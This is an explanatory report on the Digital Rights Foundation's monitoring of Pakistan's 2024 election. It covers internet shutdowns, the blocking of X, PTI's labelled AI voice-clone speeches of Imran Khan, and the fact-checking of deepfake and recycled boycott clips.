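# The Digital Rights Foundation on deepfakes and disinformation in Pakistan's 2024 election

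## What is the Digital Rights Foundation, and under what restrictions was the 2024 election fought?

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) is a Pakistani non-profit organisation that works on online abuse, privacy and freedom of expression. According to IDRC, a Canadian agency that funds development research, the lawyer Nighat Dad founded it in 2012. She was still its director in late 2026. DRF monitored Pakistan's general election of 8 February 2024, the country's first since tools for imitating a person's voice or face became cheap. Speeches and videos made with artificial intelligence circulated during the election, and the authorities repeatedly cut internet and mobile services.

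DRF's best-known service is a helpline for people who face harassment online. Dad launched it in 2016 with prize money, according to *Nighat Dad, Pakistan’s digital warrior battling the patriarchy* in the English-language daily Dawn. Many callers are women facing blackmail or a threat to publish intimate images. DRF calls such abuse technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), a term that covers gender-based threats and harassment carried out with digital tools. *DRF Annual Report 2025* (Jawad, 2026) records 3,012 new cases in 2025, 1,709 of them from women, and more than 23,000 since the helpline opened. In the month of the election, the helpline received 236 complaints, half of them from women, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *February 2024 Newsletter* (2024). The organisation also gives free legal help, trains journalists and students, and publishes research on platforms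 and on Pakistan's main law on online offences, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA). For the 2024 vote it added a monitoring project, the Election Desk.

Synthetic media is audio, images, video or text that someone has generated or substantially altered with AI, whether or not to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is a synthetic voice modelled on recordings of a real speaker that can read out any text. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. During the 2024 election, the jailed politician Imran Khan campaigned through speeches in a cloned voice, the first of which his party labelled as AI-generated. On the eve of the vote, fake clips showed candidates calling for a boycott.

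### The parties, the missing symbol and the count

Three parties dominate Pakistani politics. Khan, a former cricketer who became prime minister in 2018, leads Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI). Nawaz Sharif, also a former prime minister, leads the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz (PML-N), and the Bhutto Zardari family leads the Pakistan People's Party (PPP). The military also has enormous influence over who forms a government, according to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and internet freedom around the world.

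Khan lost office in a no-confidence vote in April 2022. His arrest on 9 May 2023 set off nationwide protests in which some protesters attacked military installations, and the police detained hundreds of PTI members and supporters. On 5 August 2023 a trial court convicted him in a case about state gifts, and he was still in prison on election day. Three more convictions followed within days of one another, shortly before the vote. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, sent an Observer Group led by former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan. The group wrote in its final report, *Pakistan General Election* (2024), that the timing of these convictions "naturally raises suspicions" of a political motive. It also noted that the Supreme Court had reversed a lifetime ban on politicians just before nominations, which revived Sharif's career.

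PTI also had to contest the election without its symbol. Pakistani ballot papers carry a picture for each party, and PTI's was a cricket bat. The Election Commission of Pakistan withheld the bat because it found fault with the party's internal elections, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. PTI's candidates therefore had to stand as independents, each with a different picture, and Khan's supporters had to find out which one to look for in their constituency. The Commonwealth observers accepted that the commission had a legal basis, but called the consequences highly disproportionate to the offence. Because of the decision, PTI also lost its claim to the reserved seats that parties receive in proportion to their results.

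PTI also struggled to campaign by ordinary means. The observers received reports of arrests, raids on homes and offices, and unexplained disappearances of party members. The party had no access to television, as AFP reported in The Daily Star's *PTI navigates blackouts to keep campaign alive*. PTI moved its rallies, fundraising and advice to voters online, so internet cuts then hurt it more than they hurt its rivals.

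The result surprised almost everyone. Independents backed by PTI won 93 of 264 seats in the National Assembly, Index on Censorship reported. PML-N took 75 and the PPP 54. No party won a majority, and the PPP supported a coalition led by PML-N.

PTI says it won more. According to Freedom House's *Pakistan at the Polls*, the authorities stopped releasing results for several hours once the independents' strength became clear, and PTI's lead then shrank. The Commonwealth observers compared polling station forms with constituency totals and found discrepancies that "may have resulted in some candidates being unlawfully returned". However, a video from a Lahore printing press, which PTI presented as proof of rigging after the polls, was discredited within hours, according to a digest of press reports in the February edition of Freedom Network's *Digital Pakistan Monitor* (2024).

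### Outages before the vote

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut in internet or mobile service. Throttling slows a service until it is barely usable, and users often cannot tell it from a shutdown. Pakistan had plenty of experience with both. In May 2023, after Khan's first arrest, the authorities restricted access for four days and blocked Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). The regulator had also briefly blocked TikTok in 2020 and 2021, when Khan himself was prime minister.

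During the campaign, internet access was disrupted nationwide on 17 December 2023, 7 January 2024 and 20 January 2024. Dawn pointed out that all three disruptions coincided with PTI's online events. The 7 January event was a telethon to raise money and launch the manifesto, and the 20 January event was another fundraiser. Bytes for All, a Pakistani internet-freedom group, recorded four shutdowns in January alone, each lasting hours, so the usual count of three since December may be too low.

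The caretaker government, which Pakistan has before every general election, blamed the outages on "technical and system installation issues" and offered no guarantee against more, according to the January edition of Freedom Network's *Digital Pakistan Monitor* (2024). The regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), said system upgrades would continue for two or three months. This technical explanation is weak because it does not readily account for social media failing three times, each time during a broadcast by the same party. Telecom operators, who would know about a fault in their own networks, also complained publicly about throttling and blocking after the January telethon. This evidence does not prove who gave an order, and the Commonwealth observers wrote only that interruptions "appeared" to coincide with one party's events.

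There is better evidence for the blocking of individual websites. PTI had set up a portal on insaf.pk, with a back-up at pticandidates.com, where voters could look up their candidate's new symbol. On 26 January the party reported that both were inaccessible inside Pakistan, according to Dawn's *PTI says its websites ‘blocked’ in Pakistan ahead of Feb 8 polls*. Within hours a near-perfect copy of the main site appeared, filled with false information for voters, according to the AFP report in eNCA's *Khan's party navigates Pakistan blackouts to keep campaign alive*. The block made the copy harder to recognise as fake, since voters who could not open the real page had little to compare it with. On 31 January the PTA also blocked Fact Focus, an investigative news site, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Pakistan restricts internet in Balochistan ahead of polls, blocks news website*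 (2024).

The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) tested all three sites using OONI Probe, its free program that volunteers run to try opening websites from their own connections and upload the results. Xynou (2024), in *Pakistan blocked PTI political party sites and investigative news platform*, analysed the results from 15 January to 7 February. When a browser opens a secure site, it first sends a message called the ClientHello, which normally includes the site's name in readable form. In many of the Pakistani tests, the connection was reset immediately after this message, which fits filtering equipment that reads the name and cuts the connection. In several other tests, the domain-name system, which looks up websites' addresses, replied that the site did not exist.

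The same signs appeared on several networks, which makes an ordinary server failure unlikely. Xynou acknowledges that volunteers mostly started testing after the press had reported the blocks, so there is little data from earlier months for comparison, and OONI cannot independently determine when the blocks began.

On 24 January the Sindh High Court ordered the government and the PTA to keep the internet running until 8 February. Jibran Nasir, a lawyer standing as an independent, had brought the petition. According to Freedom Network's summary, the order made an exception for cases in which the "relevant rules" on suspension applied, though it is often described as unconditional. The exception gave the government an argument it could use later.

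### The cut on election day

On 7 February, the day before the vote, two bombings in the south-western province of Balochistan killed dozens of people. The caretaker interior minister said he would consider suspending the internet if a province or district asked for it. The PTA promised that service would continue. On the morning of 8 February, the interior ministry suspended mobile phone and data services across the country, citing security threats.

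The order suspending mobile service did not cover fixed-line broadband, according to Siddiqui (2024) in *Pakistan Elections 2024*, an article for the Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks outages. Siddiqui and Freedom House both report that the cut lasted ten hours. In the Internet Society's (2024) log, it lasted thirteen, from about 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. local time. Either way, it covered most or all of the voting. Pakistan had suspended mobile service before for protests, festivals and local polls, but never on the day of a nationwide general election.

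Seerat Khan, a member of DRF's staff, explained one consequence in an article for Global Voices (2024), an international network of bloggers and journalists. To find their polling station, voters texted their identity-card number to 8300 and received a reply with the polling station, block code and constituency numbers. This required a mobile signal, and there was none on 8 February, so even voters with home broadband could not use the service.

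It is difficult to say how much harm this did, since neither Seerat Khan nor the news reports estimated how many voters gave up. Voters who had looked up their details earlier were unaffected, and DRF's polling-day guide, issued the day before, began by advising people to check their polling station. But election monitors told *The Wall Street Journal*, as Semafor relayed, that many residents found their voting location had changed. Abdul Jabbar, a forty-year-old voter quoted by Dawn, could not use the service and found the right place only with the help of PTI supporters. PTI said afterwards that it had prepared for a cut and equipped its stalls to guide people.

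Her article also wrongly describes the mobile blackout as still in place at the time of writing. It quotes a post of 10 February, more than a day after service returned according to the Internet Society's timings. Part of the text may have been written on election day and never updated.

The mobile shutdown more clearly harmed the count, because presiding officers were supposed to send results digitally from polling stations and could not do so without mobile service. The Commonwealth observers concluded that this significantly reduced the transparency of the process. It also removed a way to check whether the polling stations' figures matched the constituency totals, which became the main point of dispute after the election.

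Nighat Dad told AFP the same day that the shutdown was "an attack on the democratic rights of Pakistanis" and that cutting access to information would "create more chaos" instead of solving a security problem. She placed the shutdown in a longer history in *The net must go on*, an opinion piece published on polling day. She argued that shutdowns keep voters from information, damage the economy, raise tensions and erode trust in elections, and asked the government to stop ordering them at election time.

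She writes that when Pakistan last held general elections, in 2018, there were at least eleven documented shutdowns. Not all of these were election shutdowns, because *Pakistan’s caretaker government and election commission must ensure open and secure internet*, an open letter from the #KeepItOn coalition, a global alliance against shutdowns, gives the same number for the whole year. DRF was not among the letter's listed signatories.

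The ministry's security argument had a real basis. Bombings in Balochistan had just killed dozens of people, and militants can use phones to coordinate attacks or set off bombs. But the ministry never explained the scale of the suspension, and a day earlier the minister had spoken of requests from particular provinces or districts. When the Sindh High Court asked for reasons, the PTA answered in March that the interior ministry had requested the suspension and that the regulator had a legal duty to comply. That hardly explained why Lahore and Karachi had to lose phone service because of an attack hundreds of kilometres away. Dad's prediction of chaos proved fairly accurate for the count and the text service.

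### The block on X

X went down across the country on 10 February, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. On 17 February a senior bureaucrat accused the chief justice and a top election official of rigging the vote, according to Arab News' *Leading VPN brand raises censorship concerns as Pakistan faces fifth Internet restriction* (2024). A lasting block began that day, leaving X largely inaccessible. To read it, people needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, but some VPNs soon stopped working too.

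For weeks the authorities admitted nothing. On the fourth day Seerat Khan asked the PTA on X, "How is there no accountability around this?", and Global Voices' *Silenced voices* (2024) reproduces her post. On 22 February the Sindh High Court told the PTA to restore the platform fully and without interruption, according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan court directs telecom authority to fully restore social media website X* (2024), but the PTA did not comply.

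In March DRF signed a joint statement with some fifty individuals and 27 other organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Pakistan Bar Council. Digital Rights Monitor's *Pakistan* (2024) lists the signatories. They asked the PTA to explain the disruption, protested against the blocking of VPNs, and wanted parliament to repeal Section 37 of PECA, which empowers the PTA to block online content. They argued that shutdowns and blocks silence political voices and help misinformation spread. The counterfeit PTI website is a good example, though a single case does not show how common the effect was.

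The interior ministry first denied that there was a ban on X, but in April 2024 it admitted to the Islamabad High Court that it had ordered one. It cited national security, violations of Pakistani law, and X's failure to register under rules issued in 2021. The PTA told the Sindh court that the order rested on reports from intelligence agencies, according to The Standard's *PTA Informs SHC X Blocked on Instructions of Interior Ministry*. In July the ministry also called X's refusal to register and to comply with the PTA's requests an affront to national sovereignty, according to JURIST's *Pakistan tells Sindh High Court its ban on X was legitimate* (2024).

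These reasons do not explain the timing of the block. X could have been in breach of the 2021 rules at any time since they came into force, but the block came on the day of the rigging allegation. The state also did not treat X as too dangerous to use. The Standard's *Interior Ministry Defends Ban on X in Sindh High Court* reports that government officials were still posting on the platform even though the ministry called it a "threat to peace and national security".

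The courts acted slowly and did little to end the ban on X. On 17 April 2024 the Sindh High Court gave the ministry one week to withdraw the 17 February letter that had started the ban, according to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Sindh High Court Orders Restoration of Social Media Platform X*. The block continued. Digital Rights Monitor's *PAKISTAN* (2024) reports that in September a PTA lawyer told the same court that the regulator had withdrawn its notification, but a second PTA lawyer contradicted this and users found X as inaccessible as before.

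X came back on 7 May 2025, nearly fifteen months after the block began, during a short military conflict with India. The PTA's chairman confirmed it that day, according to Dawn's *PTA restores X access across Pakistan* (2025), while DRF called the restoration partial in its note *Partial Restoration of X (Twitter) Amid Ongoing Regional Tensions* (2025). Lifting the block during a conflict casts doubt on the official grounds for it, which were false content and national security. Freedom House's *Pakistan*, a later report on internet freedom, says X was then a source of much misinformation about the fighting, some of it from accounts linked to the Pakistani government.

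Dawn (2025) reported that a three-judge bench of the Lahore High Court disposed of the petitions before it on 24 November 2025 because X was working again. The bench did not rule on the petitioners' argument that the Constitution does not allow the government to impose such curbs on citizens' fundamental rights.

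## Which AI-generated content circulated, and how was it made and exposed?

Pakistan's parties used AI for their own publicity during the campaign, and PTI became known abroad for authorised speeches in Imran Khan's cloned voice. Other people, whom fact-checkers did not identify, made fake recordings of PTI politicians speaking. Most of these clips surfaced on 7 February, the day before the vote, with the message that PTI was boycotting the election.

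### How PTI made the speech of 17 December

PTI had no access to television or physical rallies, so it held a "virtual rally" on the night of 17 December 2023. The five-hour live stream ran on Facebook, X and YouTube despite disruption to social media. A four-minute speech in Khan's voice played near the end.

An AFP report in Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) describes how PTI made the video. Khan sent brief notes out of prison through his lawyers, and someone, whom AFP does not name, expanded them into a full script in his rhetorical style. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) says the lawyers did this. The Nation's *In the “Year of Elections,” Is AI on the Ballot?* reports that PTI's digital team used a tool from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, to train a voice clone on a selection of Khan's past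 speeches. The clone read out the script, and the team laid the audio over old footage and still photographs, with genuine clips of Khan speaking at the beginning and the end. At intervals a caption identified the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

Cloning the voice in Urdu was difficult. Jibran Ilyas, the US-based head of PTI's social media, told Dawn in January that his team went through 36 iterations to reach "65pc diction accuracy". The article does not explain how the team measured this, so the figure is best read as the team's own estimate of how well the clone pronounced Urdu.

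Ilyas found the imperfect match with Khan's voice reassuring, because "People can tell it's not real". His colleague Azhar Mashwani had drawn the opposite conclusion a month earlier in Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023). He estimated the match at 60 to 65% and said this "made people believe that Mr Khan actually delivered the speech".

There is some evidence both that listeners could tell the voice was cloned and that they couldn't. Syed Muhammad Ashar, a business manager in Lahore, told AFP that the speech "wasn't very convincing" and that its grammar was strange. But in the experiment reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, and about 80% of the time they thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person. PTI's clone may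 have been easier to spot than those in the experiment, and viewers also had the caption. But the genuine clips at either end made the whole speech sound more authentic, and anyone who watched between captions had to judge by sound alone. Nighat Dad, DRF's director, asked in the same January article how voters without digital literacy would tell genuine from synthetic media.

It is also unclear how PTI got past ElevenLabs' safeguard. According to Maginative's *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone*, the company typically requires a user to read a prompt aloud within a time limit, to compare the live voice with the uploaded samples. Khan is very unlikely to have done this from prison. PTI says it had his notes and therefore his consent, but if his party could pass the check without him, someone acting without his consent might be able to as well.

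AFP and DW both report that more than 4.5 million people watched the rally across the three platforms. VOA's *Pakistan’s Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology* puts the YouTube audience at 1.4 million. VOA also writes that Khan and PTI at first denied using AI. This is probably a mistake, since AFP's report of 18 December already describes the caption and quotes Ilyas explaining why the party cloned the voice.

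### Were the later speeches labelled?

PTI played a second AI speech on 21 January 2024, at the end of a two-hour online convention. The cloned voice condemned Israel's conduct in Gaza, defended Khan's foreign policy and attacked the crackdown on PTI. Aaj News' *PTI uses AI for second time to share Imran Khan’s message* (2024) reports that Ilyas announced the speech on X as the "2nd authorized AI voice msg of Imran Khan". A post by PTI's student wing, which Daily Pakistan reproduces, also marked the voice as AI-generated. Both labels were in posts about the speech, and it is unclear whether the recording itself had a caption. A caption inside a video remains when someone downloads and reposts it, but the text of the original post is easily lost.

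The best-known speech came out in the early hours of 10 February, while officials were still counting votes. In a video about a minute long, Khan's cloned voice congratulated his supporters and rejected Nawaz Sharif's claim to have won. The pictures of Khan came from genuine footage. The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024) confirms that the video had a disclaimer about its AI origins, and DailyAI's *Ex-Pakistan Prime Minister Imran Khan declares election victory in AI form* (2024) translates it as "produced by artificial intelligence". AFP, in Malay Mail's *AI-generated party video has Khan claiming victory in Pakistan election* (2024), counted this as the party's fourth AI video, so PTI probably released another between the January convention and the count. It is unclear whether that one had a label.

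The disclaimer covered only the voice. *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) reports that the clone also announced that PTI had won "with a two-thirds majority". That would be 176 of the 264 declared seats, but PTI-backed independents won 93 according to the official results. PTI disputes those results, but viewers who understood the disclaimer could still come away with a very doubtful account of the election.

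PTI had not always been so open about AI. In May 2023, after Khan's first arrest, his X account posted a picture of a woman facing riot police. France 24 reported that the picture was AI-generated, and its creator later confirmed that he had used the image generator Midjourney, according to VOA.

PML-N also used AI, though less visibly. Muzakir Ijaz, who led its digital strategy with a team of thirty, told Dawn that the party had made AI content to promote an October 2023 rally for Nawaz Sharif's return from exile. He said the tools were useful for images but poor at Urdu, so the party made limited use of them. By mid-January, AI-generated voiceovers of political figures, campaign songs and promotional images were all over social media.

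### Basharat Raja's altered video

On 7 February PTI complained of three days of trickery. It said people had spread false news that its candidates had retired or that the party had replaced them, and had put out posters of fake candidates, fraudulent online adverts and robocalls. The boycott clips were in addition to these.

Muhammad Basharat Raja was PTI's candidate in constituency NA-55. In a video that spread on Facebook and X on 7 February, he complains that the authorities are harassing his party's campaigners and says he has taken the matter to the Election Commission. Then he announces that he is boycotting the election on Khan's call.

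Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking outlet, found the original video by searching X in Urdu for Raja's name and the words "election video". Raja had posted it himself on 1 February. The two versions are identical until about 2 minutes 28 seconds, when the voice in the viral clip changes and the lips and face begin to move stiffly. In the original, his voice stays the same throughout and he never mentions a boycott.

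The forger kept more than two minutes of a real complaint and replaced only its ending. The clip was hard to dismiss because someone who remembered the original would recognise most of it, and a boycott was a plausible conclusion to a speech about harassment.

Raja posted a video denial the same day. In Samaa TV's translation, he said people were spreading fake AI videos and that he would win his seat by a huge lead. PTI also denied any boycott. Soch Fact Check counted 62,000 views on one X post of the clip, and AFP's *Fractious poll fertile ground for disinformation* (2024), published in The Express Tribune, reported nearly 130,000 on X.

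There is very strong evidence that someone altered the video, since anyone can compare the two versions. The evidence that they used AI is good but less direct, resting on the stiff face, the change of voice and Raja's statement. Soch Fact Check did not run the clip through detection software.

### The fake recording of Imran Khan

An audio clip supposedly of Khan himself circulated on X late on 7 February. The voice greets "my fellow Pakistanis", lists the loss of the party's symbol and the arrests of its workers, and says that with no hope of justice, PTI has decided to boycott the election. Soch Fact Check traced one widely seen copy to a user whose caption mocked Khan for fearing defeat.

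Three fact-checking teams examined the clip and reached conclusions of very different strength. For *AI Voice Clone Of Imran Khan Falsely Claims He Is Boycotting Polls*, an article on the Indian site BOOM, Gandhi (2024) ran part of the clip through a program called AI Voice Detector. The program estimated a 59% chance that the voice was AI-generated, which is not much above even odds. The article still states as fact that someone made the clip with a cloning tool.

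Soch Fact Check was more careful, calling the clip "likely AI-generated" but saying it could not independently investigate its authenticity. Its evidence was circumstantial. Adiala Jail had strict security, and only one photograph of Khan, and no video, had reached the media since his arrest, so it considered a genuine new recording improbable.

Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024) has the firmest evidence that a recording was fake. Tanmay Srivastava, an audio forensics specialist, noticed a flat intonation, mechanical "s" and "t" sounds, and white noise that someone seemed to have added later to make the recording sound real. Srivastava attributed a crack in the voice at 38 seconds to several layers of audio overlaid to correct the pronunciation of a word. Separately, a team under Mayank Vatsa at IIT Jodhpur, an Indian technical university, tested the clip with four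 deep-learning models. Two gave confidence scores above 0.9 that it was fake, and one gave the maximum of 1. The article does not include a score for every model or the models' error rates on Urdu speech. Still, agreement between a specialist and several models is much stronger evidence than a 59% score from one consumer tool.

It is easier to show that the clip was false than that AI made it. PTI disowned it on the day it appeared. Khan's X account also posted a real video, recorded before his arrest, in which he asked people to vote the next day and to take everyone they knew. PTI's candidates then stood as planned. The boycott was made up, whether AI or a human impersonator produced the audio.

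The party's own AI speeches had made this fake more believable. Supporters had already heard Khan's cloned voice deliver authorised messages from jail, so a slightly robotic sound no longer proved that a message was false. Listeners could identify an authorised speech by its release on the party's own accounts, but someone who received only the audio file could not see where it came from.

### Marwat, Panjutha and Rashid

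In other clips, PTI figures appeared to endorse the supposed decision. Sher Afzal Marwat, the party's senior vice-president, seemed to "stand with" it, Naeem Haider Panjutha, one of Khan's lawyers, seemed to have discussed it with Khan, and Yasmin Rashid, a former Punjab health minister running against Nawaz Sharif, seemed to support it. According to one caption on the Marwat clip, five major candidates had already pulled out, so each new fake could seem to confirm the others. The shared storyline suggests coordination, but people could also have copied a successful idea. PTI blamed the "controlled media" and the regime, but the fact-checks do not establish who made any of the clips.

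The Marwat case is the most thoroughly documented of the three. A Facebook profile that called itself "Fact Check" posted the clip on 8 February. Soch Fact Check noticed that the audio did not match Marwat's lip movements and looked for the original. Videos from 29 January showed him in the same clothes, but without the man who stands beside him in the clip. A fan page had a clip that included that man, but Marwat's hands were in a different position. A video from the same day on Capital TV's YouTube channel matched in everything except the audio. In it, Marwat asks people to vote for the man next to him, Syed Muhammad Ali Bokhari.

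Goel (2024), writing for Logically Facts, found the same footage on two other news channels and matched a moment when Marwat briefly looks down. Marwat had denied any boycott, and he won his seat with 117,988 votes. Both checks prove the new soundtrack false, but they are weaker evidence of how it was made, because audio that is out of step with the lips could also come from ordinary dubbing. A Pakistani journalist consulted by Goel believed that the forger had used AI lip-syncing. Soch Fact Check said in its verdict that someone had doctored the video with AI, but in its analysis it called this only likely.

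Soch Fact Check also traced Panjutha's clip to its source, a 30 December video in which he complains that officials have rejected his nomination papers. The account that posted the fake had dropped one letter from his username and had two followers, while his real account had more than 266,900. The audio was again completely out of sync, and the outlet concluded that the video "is doctored or could be a deepfake".

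The verdict on Rashid's clip is among the most confident, but the evidence for it is the thinnest. The 25-second video was supposedly leaked from custody, where she had been since May 2023. Soch Fact Check declared it AI-generated because of odd lip movements, blurred pixels around the mouth and a voice unlike hers in an interview a year earlier, but did not find any original footage. The voice could just as easily be a human imitator's as a bad clone. Azhar Mashwani confirmed for PTI that Rashid had made no statement about a boycott, and party workers were still asking people to vote for her. The boycott was clearly false, but the claim that AI produced the video needed more support. Soch Fact Check had better evidence on Panjutha and drew a more cautious conclusion.

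Fakes in this election could come from human impersonators as well as AI. Samaa TV reports that a man posing as Rana Atif, a PTI-backed independent, appeared in a video announcing that he would join PML-N. Atif released his own video exposing the impostor.

### The fake PML-N boycott

A clip of Nawaz Sharif calling for an election boycott also circulated on 7 February, but it was real footage, not AI-generated. An X account posing as PML-N's official one posted the 16-second clip and said it showed an emergency press conference. Soch Fact Check ran stills from the clip through a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, and found a longer version in the Associated Press archive. It showed Sharif announcing a boycott of an earlier election, under the military ruler Pervez Musharraf.

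The fact-check's verdict misdates the press conference to July 2015, when the agency uploaded the video to YouTube. Its text gives the recording date as 29 November 2007. Adhikari (2024), who checked the clip for Logically Facts, dates it to 30 November 2007.

The remaining evidence for a PML-N boycott was just as simple. Soch Fact Check examined a screenshot of a post supposedly by Maryam Nawaz Sharif, the party's senior vice-president, and found no such post on her account. The username also had a lowercase "m" where hers has a capital. Other screenshots imitated the news channels Geo and SAMAA. The fake party account claimed that hackers had taken over the real one, which gave readers a reason to ignore the party's denials.

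This record contradicts part of an article DRF's Seerat Khan wrote for Global Voices. She reported that on the eve of the election a string of deepfake videos showed candidates of both PTI and PML-N calling for a boycott. This is right for PTI, but for PML-N the fact-checkers found an old video, fabricated screenshots and impostor accounts, and no deepfake. AFP's survey of election falsehoods likewise reports false boycott claims about both parties and mentions a deepfake only in Raja's case. A PML-N deepfake may have circulated without anyone checking it, but Khan's article does not identify one. She seems to have merged the boycott rumours about both parties with the AI fakes about PTI.

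### How far the fakes spread

| Supposed boycott call | Genuine recording behind it | Reported views on X | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sher Afzal Marwat | TV footage, 29 January 2024 | over 477,700 and over 120,100 (two posts) | Soch Fact Check |
| Nawaz Sharif | Agency footage, November 2007 | over 245,000 | Adhikari |
| Imran Khan (audio) | None found | over 175,000 | VOA |
| Yasmin Rashid | None found | over 143,000 (several posts) | Soch Fact Check |
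| Basharat Raja | His own video, 1 February 2024 | nearly 130,000 | The Express Tribune |
| Naeem Panjutha | His own video, 30 December 2023 | close to 200 | Soch Fact Check |

The old Sharif clip drew more views than any of the PTI fakes except Marwat's, so using AI did not clearly help forgers reach more people. A TikTok video, also made without AI, falsely presented the number of printed ballots as evidence of a plan to stuff ballot boxes. It got nearly 50,000 likes, according to The Express Tribune. The printers had produced two ballots per voter because Pakistanis were electing national and provincial assemblies on the same day.

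The view counts for the five PTI fakes add up to just over a million, less than a quarter of the audience that AFP reported for the December rally. The true total was higher, because the clips also spread on Facebook, for which the fact-checkers gave no view counts. However, one person can account for several views, and not everyone who watched a clip necessarily believed it. Many viewers may also have seen the denials. Seerat Khan wrote that the boycott videos "disillusioned many voters and supporters", but she cites no survey or interviews for this, and view counts cannot show whether anyone stayed at home.

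## How did DRF monitor the election, and what did it find?

DRF collected harmful political posts from November 2023, three months before the vote, until March 2024. It published the results that December in *Platforms at the Polls* (2024). Its monitoring dealt mainly with sexist attacks on women in politics and journalism, including both ordinary abuse and AI-generated images.

### The Election Desk and its tipline

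The Digital Rights Foundation's *January 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the launch of the Election Desk. DRF said on the Desk's website that it would collect data on hate speech, disinformation, technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV) and gendered disinformation, which is false or degrading content that attacks people, mostly women, through their gender or sexuality. It also planned to record internet shutdowns and human rights abuses before, during and after the election, and to gather examples of disinformation made with AI.

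The Desk's remit was broad, and DRF did not describe it consistently. In its February newsletter, DRF called the Desk a "mapping project" for network shutdowns and blocked sites, and left out hate speech and AI. The website offered some practical material, including a list of political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It also contained mock-Latin placeholder text, so DRF may have built it in a hurry.

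DRF had already opened a WhatsApp tipline, according to the Digital Rights Foundation's *November 2023 Newsletter* (2023). People could send a screenshot or link to a chatbot called Mithu, which collected examples of gendered disinformation. By January DRF was inviting reports of misleading content in general. Researchers cannot search private WhatsApp messages, so they need recipients to forward them, and a tipline makes forwarding easy. But it only works if enough people know about it, and DRF's newsletters for November, January and February do not give the number of reports Mithu received.

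On 21 February 2024, less than two weeks after the vote, DRF briefed the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of campaign groups, on the Desk's findings. It did not publish the full study until December.

### Workshops and nine tips

DRF also trained people to deal with online abuse and false content. In January, 25 people attended its Islamabad workshop on online harms during elections, and 28 people from different religious backgrounds attended another in Karachi. In Peshawar, 30 journalists spent a day learning to verify sources and check facts, with support from Meta. The February newsletter reports a similar Meta-supported workshop for 31 journalists in Islamabad. These four events reached 114 people, very few for such a large country, though a journalist who learns to check a video can correct it for a large audience.

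For everyone else, the Digital Rights Foundation published nine tips for spotting generated content:

1. Look for unnecessary details, such as extra fingers or warped backdrops.
2. Look for repeated patterns in skin, clothing or objects.
3. Check for highlights and shadows that defy physics.
4. Check whether the background is unnaturally smooth or distorted.
5. Look for colours that spill over lines, or floating hair.
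6. Examine reflections and transparent materials.
7. Watch for distorted facial features and movements.
8. Look for typing errors, wrong fonts and odd formatting.
9. Be suspicious of short sentences, repeated words and meaningless text.

None of the tips covers cloned voices, although PTI had played its first speech in Imran Khan's cloned voice the month before. The fake recording of Khan announcing a boycott was audio only, so visual tips could not help the people who received it. The advice on faces could have helped viewers of Basharat Raja's altered video.

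All nine tips concern flaws in the content itself. Fact-checkers had much stronger evidence that the Raja and Marwat clips were fake because they found the original recordings, a method that works even when a forgery looks perfect. The tip about typing errors is doubtful for ordinary text, because people often make them and language models seldom do. It makes more sense for text inside images, which image generators often garbled at the time.

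### The 225 posts

Digital Rights Foundation researchers analysed 225 posts from TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, according to the study's press release, *DRF's report records rampant harmful content spread on platforms* (2024). They classed 163, or 72%, as gendered disinformation. The other 62 fell under broader disinformation, misinformation, fake news, hate speech and generative AI. At least 47 posts targeted journalists covering the election, with gendered insults and trolling that included threats of physical assault. Another 13 targeted ethnic, indigenous and transgender communities.

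DRF also added up what parties, or accounts supporting them, spent on Facebook and Instagram ads. Two of the big spenders were smaller parties: the Istehkam-e-Pakistan Party (IPP), which former PTI politicians founded in 2023, and the Islamist Jamaat-e-Islami (JI).

| Party | Gendered disinformation posts against it | Advertising on Meta's platforms, PKR million |
|---|---|---|
| PML-N | 76 | 0.79 |
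| PTI | 61 | 25 |
| PPP | 19 | 5 |
| IPP | no figure | 13 |
| JI | no figure | 6 |
| Sum of the rows above | 156 | 49.79 |
| Total according to DRF | 163 | 54 |

Neither column adds up to DRF's total. Seven gendered posts fall outside the party counts and may have attacked other parties or women outside party politics. If DRF assigned each post to only one target, at most seven of the 47 posts about journalists were gendered disinformation, even though DRF describes gendered insults against journalists. Perhaps it put insults that made no false claim in another category, or also counted some attacks on journalists under a party. DRF does not say which in its press release.

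Most of the posts counted for PML-N were about one person, Maryam Nawaz, who became chief minister of Punjab after the election. The party's high count may therefore reflect her prominence more than any general hostility towards its women.

A larger problem is how DRF chose the posts. *Gendered Online Hate in Pakistan* (Afzaal, Khan and colleagues, 2024), another DRF study, breaks the same sample down by platform. X supplied 179 posts, or 80%, while 17 came from Instagram, 12 from Facebook, nine from TikTok and three from YouTube. The other five were "directly distributed", which may mean they came in private messages. Yet YouTube had 71.7 million users in Pakistan in early 2023, according to Nighat Dad's *Digital campaigns* in The News. The block on X also covered the last six weeks of the collection period. The breakdown therefore reflects where DRF found posts more than where Pakistanis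 encountered them.

The sample also cannot show how common such content was. DRF gathered posts because they were harmful, so its finding that 72% were gendered disinformation does not mean that the same share of all election falsehoods was, or of all political posts. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose posts without regard to whether they were abusive, then count the abusive ones.

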